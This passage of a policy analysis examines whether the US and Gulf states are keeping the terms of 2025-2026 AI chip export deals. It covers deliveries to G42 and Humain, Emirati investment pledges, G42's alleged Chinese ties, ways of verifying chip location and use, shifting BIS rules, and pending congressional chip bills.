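Better measurement could reduce some of the uncertainty. Data-centre operators could publish chip failure rates by age. Researchers could run each new open-weight model on the same H100 server and record the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks, which would separate software gains from gains due to newer hardware. For Huawei, the useful figures are the number of working chips installed outside China, their prices and their delivery times. If Moonshot loses its overseas chips, the dates and quality of its next two or three major models will show whether its forecast was right.

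## Whether either side keeps to its terms

Threatening to withhold later chips gives Washington little leverage unless the recipient believes it will get them by keeping its promises. Those promises are also of little use to Washington if nobody can check whether they are kept. More than a year and a half after the Gulf deals of May 2025, each side has reason to doubt that the other will keep to its terms.

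### What has arrived

Under the reported quota of 500,000 chips a year for the Emirates, G42's one-fifth share would have been 200,000 for 2025 and 2026 combined. The Commerce Department publicly approved 35,000, and delivery was slow. Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the Emirati ambassador, Yousef Al Otaiba, announced on 8 May 2026 that a "first batch" had arrived and more chips were on the way, but gave no number. In July, Just Security reported that nothing beyond that batch had reached G42 before BIS changed the rules.

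| Recipient | Announced or reported | Publicly approved | Known deliveries and plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 a year (press report) | 35,000 in November 2025 (official summary); no licence needed from July 2026 (legal text) | A first batch by May 2026, size unstated (press report) |
| Humain | 600,000 over three years (company announcement) | 35,000 in November 2025 (official summary) | Some chips in December 2025, number unstated; about 27,000 planned from late 2026 (press reports) |

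The table leaves out chips that American companies took to the Gulf under their own licences. It may also understate how many chips G42 has now received. Since July, sellers have been able to supply the company without applying to BIS, so its deliveries could have grown without any new approval being announced.

*Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* (Hancock, 2026) has the latest Saudi figure. It reports that Humain and Nvidia agreed in October 2026 to deploy about 27,000 processors, starting in the last quarter of the year. Larger deployments should follow from mid-2027. The 27,000 are 4.5 per cent of the 600,000 that Humain announced.

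American licensing explains only part of the shortfall. In May Al Otaiba said that the first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would come online "very soon". On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still listed that capacity as expected in 2026. At 35,000 chips per 100 megawatts, it would support about 70,000 chips, so G42 could not have installed 200,000 there even with every licence.

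### What the Emirates have invested

It is harder to measure whether the UAE has kept its side of the bargain. In the July rule, published in the Federal Register, BIS cited Emirati investment of over $1 trillion, but that figure is a cumulative total that does not separate new investment from old. If the ten-year pledge of $1.4 trillion were spread evenly, about $233 billion would have arrived by November 2026, but the total cannot be used to check whether it did.

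The promise to match data centres in the Emirates with American ones has the same problem. *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (Mondaq, 2026), a law-firm digest, describes the Emirates' access to chips as subject to that promise, but in the July rule BIS set no schedule for the investments and no penalty for failing to make them.

Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Aleria, an Emirati AI company, will put 8,640 Nvidia processors in the United States, with plans for 16,000. It will also put 28 racks of the newer Vera Rubin generation in the Emirates, or about 2,000 processors at 72 a rack. The American site would be larger than the Emirati one, even allowing for the faster chips. But 8,640 processors are a quarter of what Commerce approved for G42 in a single decision, so the Emirates would need many more such projects to match a campus of five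 gigawatts.

### G42's Chinese ties

Bloomberg (2024), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that G42's Chinese holdings went to Lunate, an investment vehicle that Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees. The transferred fund held stakes in units of ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. Bloomberg said the transfer raised questions about whether the Emirates were keeping to the spirit of G42's secret 2023 deal with the Biden administration.

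Neither side has published the text of that deal, so it is unclear whether the transfer broke its terms. The transfer separated Chinese investments from the company that would hold the chips, which may have been all that officials wanted, but it did not stop Abu Dhabi from funding Chinese technology. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee, who are political opponents of the administration, cite reporting that G42 was trying to obscure its ties to Beijing.

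A more serious allegation is that G42 provided technology that reached Huawei and helped China extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that US intelligence agencies had learned of this in 2022, according to Middle East Eye. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). In January 2024, when the chair of a House committee on China asked the Commerce Department to consider trade curbs, G42 "categorically" denied the committee's allegations about links to the Chinese government and military industry, Space War reported.

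Middle East Eye describes the technology allegedly transferred as G42's, while the Senate Democratic staff call it American, in which case US export law could have applied. Either way, the alleged transfer came before the 2023 deal, so it would be a reason to distrust G42's promises rather than a breach of them. Just Security reports that the State Department hinted at continuing concern about sending sensitive technology to the Emirates, and suggests that G42's reported Huawei ties may be the reason.

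None of these accounts shows G42 breaking a security term after it received American chips. This is only mildly reassuring, because the terms are secret and outsiders would probably not hear about a failed inspection.

### What inspectors, reports and location checks can verify

Counting chips is the easy part. Suppose a company has 35,000 of them and has secretly moved 5 per cent to China. An inspector who picks 90 serial numbers at random and asks to see each chip will almost certainly discover a gap:

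chance of finding at least one missing = 1 − 0.95^90 ≈ 99%

If the company has moved only 1 per cent of the chips, the inspector needs to check 459 for the same confidence. The method works only if the serial numbers come from the manufacturer, the inspector chooses the sample, and the operator has no time to borrow chips from elsewhere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

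The Megaspeed case shows that an inspection may settle little. US officials inspected the Singapore company on site in June 2025, four months after Singapore's police and customs had opened their own investigation, according to HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce agents spent months investigating suspected smuggling before the Justice Department took over in late 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List only in November 2026, 17 months after the visit. The department says it followed proper procedure, and Megaspeed denies evading export controls. Either the visit produced nothing decisive or officials were slow to act on what they found.

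Written reports can cover more than visits, but they depend on what the company records. Sales records, for example, do not always show where chips are. Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips are in use there, according to 2025 figures reported by HeadTopics. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong explained that most chips sold through Singapore go straight to other countries. He said Singapore does track the chips installed in its own data centres and can help American officials check them.

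Location checks would show whether a chip is where its owner says it is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. That is the price of about 40 H100s. If chipmakers added the necessary software, BIS could use the network to watch for physical smuggling between inspections.

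Finding out who uses the chips is much harder. Electricity meters can show that a large cluster is running, but not for whom. Software that analyses power use, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy when the operator cooperated, but researchers have not systematically tested it against an operator that disguises its work. A Chinese company's training run can also look exactly like a Malaysian company's, so an inspector has to check contracts and ownership records. A customer can split its work among several providers to stay below a limit at each.

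Meters built into the chips would help to verify how much computing an operator does. By one estimate, such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Even then, the meters would count operations without identifying the customer. The United States can therefore check the older promise, that chips will stay where they are, much better than the newer one, that Chinese companies will not use too many of them remotely.

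### How often Washington changes its mind

Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS published a worldwide licensing scheme, declined to enforce it, moved the United Arab Emirates to the most favoured country group and imposed licence requirements on five other countries.

The AI Diffusion Rule stayed in the regulations after the US government dropped it in May 2025. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear from then on which parts were still valid. In the July 2026 rule, BIS explained that the regulations still required licences worldwide but that it enforced the requirement only for certain destinations, in line with its separate guidance. A Malaysian company would have found a licence requirement in the regulations that summer that BIS was not enforcing, but by the end of November it would have needed a licence.

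The treatment of the Emirates and Singapore makes it hard for other governments to see how the US rewards good behaviour. *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, recounts that Emirati officials approached the White House after the war with Iran began. They cited India, which had received better trade treatment after becoming a major US defence partner in 2016. Emirati military help persuaded American officials that the country was a reliable ally. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that this help did not prove the Emirates could keep a data centre secure.

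Singapore had investigated Megaspeed and let American officials check the company's chips. BIS added Singapore to the list of countries that need licences four months after it promoted the Emirates.

BIS can defend both decisions. Singapore is a hub for chips bound elsewhere, so chips could still be diverted even if its government cooperates. The two governments also agreed on 17 November to work on practical arrangements for trusted users. But a government deciding whether to tighten its own controls would notice that the Emirates gained more from fighting Iran than Singapore did from policing chips.

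Washington has also approved chip sales to China while asking other countries to keep their distance from it. Licensing records that a House committee chair released in November 2026 show that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, Lau and colleagues report. That is about 25 times the number it approved for G42, although the G42 chips were a newer generation. None of the Chinese orders had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted its H200 shipments to China. An Emirati official who had given up Chinese suppliers to satisfy Washington could still reasonably question why that was necessary.

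### The Trump family's cryptocurrency company

Some of the government's critics suspect that money explains the Emirates' success. According to the Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed in January 2025 to pay $500 million for their stake in World Liberty Financial. President Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. G42's chief executive and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board after the investment, according to the Senate Democratic staff.

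A second connection is MGX, the Emirati investment company whose licence applications BIS now intends to review favourably. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that MGX used World Liberty's stablecoin, a digital token designed to hold a steady value, to pay for a $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the July rule.

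The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the Emirates with members of the Trump family or World Liberty executives. He called the new rule "one of the most significant achievements of the administration".

The payments and the favourable decisions do not prove that one caused the other. If the stake did lead to chip approvals, it did so slowly, since the first large one came ten months later. The war could also explain the July rule. However, Kessler's answer covers only his own conversations, and the Emiratis had lobbied the White House directly. Even if the suspicion is wrong, it affects the bargain, because a recipient that believes access depends on personal ties will work on those ties instead of on security, and will expect to lose its advantage when the president leaves office.

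### The F-35s that the Emirates did not buy

The two governments had already failed to agree on the terms of another sensitive export. In September 2020 the Emirates signed the Abraham Accords, which normalised relations with Israel. That November the State Department notified Congress of a proposed arms package worth about $23 billion, including up to 50 F-35 stealth fighters together worth about $10.4 billion. The Emirates signed the agreement on 20 January 2021, President Trump's last day in office. The Biden administration paused the sale for review within days. In April it said the sale would go ahead, but it kept negotiating the conditions.

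One obstacle was Huawei, which supplied equipment for the Emirates' 5G network. American officials feared that China could use the network to gather information about the aircraft. In June 2021, the press reported that the United States had asked the Emirates to remove the equipment before the first jets arrived later in the decade. Emirati officials replied that they would need more time and an affordable replacement.

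The governments also disagreed about how the Emirates could use the jets and how it would protect their technology. In December 2021 the Emirates suspended the talks. An Emirati official blamed technical requirements, "sovereign operational restrictions" and the balance of costs and benefits. Earlier that month the Emirates had ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France, although Emirati officers said these were not a substitute for the F-35. In September 2024 a senior Emirati official told Reuters that the country did not expect to reopen the talks.

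The case closely resembles that of chips in some ways. The Emirates again wanted a product whose most advanced version only the United States could supply, Washington again objected to Huawei, and the buyer would again have depended on American parts and software for years. In both cases a change of president altered the terms. The dispute also shows that the Emirates will refuse a deal if the limits on how they can use an expensive purchase seem too tight.

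But chips are easier to compromise over. BIS can approve 35,000 of them and watch the results before approving more, whereas an air force has to build bases and train pilots around a jet that it will fly for decades. Microsoft can operate a data centre in Abu Dhabi on behalf of its Emirati partner, which would make little sense for a fighter squadron. Removing Huawei from G42's data centres was also a smaller job than removing it from a national phone network. The Rafale was a better second choice for an air force than Huawei's chips would be for a company that wants to train leading AI models. A quarrel over chips is therefore more likely to end in delays and partial deliveries than in a complete break.

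### What unpredictability costs the stronger side

A recipient decides whether to make a concession by comparing its prospects with and without it:

most it will give up = value of access × (chance of access if it complies − chance of access if it refuses)

Suppose access to new chips is worth $500 million to a company. If it has a 90 per cent chance of getting them by complying with US conditions and a 20 per cent chance if it refuses, it will accept conditions that cost up to $350 million. If the chances are 60 and 40 per cent, it will accept no more than $100 million. Washington has the same legal power to refuse licences in both cases, but the company will accept only less costly conditions in the second because compliance improves its chances by less.

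American policy in 2026 weakened the incentive for other countries to cooperate. Singapore cooperated and still faced new licence requirements, which makes it less likely that cooperation will be rewarded. The Emirates' promotion makes it more likely that a country can get what it wants without conceding more on China, since the Emirates made no visible new concessions.

Recipients that expect the terms to change will also prefer concessions they can undo. Lunate could sell its Chinese shares back to G42, but a demolished Huawei network would be expensive to rebuild. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested in 2025 that Gulf states might freeze payments or turn back to Chinese suppliers if they decided Washington was not keeping its promises.

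Lenders react as well. Matthias Hendrichs, a Singapore-based adviser to AI companies, told CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions*, "If you can't tell a lender when the chips arrive, the financing waits." He cited Malaysian data-centre deals that were put on hold even before the November rule, and he expected new projects to be delayed by months. These delays make American chips less attractive without making any data centre more secure.

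Keeping recipients uncertain has some advantages. Malaysia told its data centres to shun Megaspeed without waiting for a specific American threat, and G42 offers more monitoring than any published rule requires. BIS also needs to be able to react when smugglers find a new route. But recipients who comply out of nervousness will do so only while they have no other supplier. BIS could keep its freedom to react and still give notice of changes, publish its criteria and reward countries that meet them.

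### What Congress might change

Congress may soon make some of the rules harder to reverse. In early December 2026, three chip bills were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, approved them on 3 December. Both chambers still have to pass the package, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

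- The **AI Overwatch Act** would block sales of the most advanced chips to China and other countries of concern, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent one in an updated version.
- The **Chip Security Act**, as Eastland describes it, would accept inventory monitoring as an alternative to location checks.
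- The **Match Act** would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. After a period of negotiation, the administration would have to apply American controls to their companies directly.

The White House helped write the provisions on overseas data centres but had not endorsed the bills by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). An opinion article, The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, argues that the measures would make export controls law rather than something the president can bargain with. That would answer the complaint that Washington tells Gulf companies to avoid China while it licenses chip sales to Chinese buyers.

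Third countries would gain much less certainty. As reported, the bills would write into law what China may not have, but BIS would still decide whether to approve the next order from a compliant buyer in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia.

In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman warns that buyers may respond by avoiding American technology. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of US controls. Chips are harder to replace than satellite parts, so the same reaction would probably take longer.

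A more immediate worry for the Emirates is that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Several Democratic leaders have promised to investigate chip exports, and Just Security judged in July that the Emirates' new status might not survive a change of leadership in Washington. BIS will decide in April whether to extend G42's approval. It can do so without a vote in Congress, but the official who signs the extension may have to defend it under subpoena.
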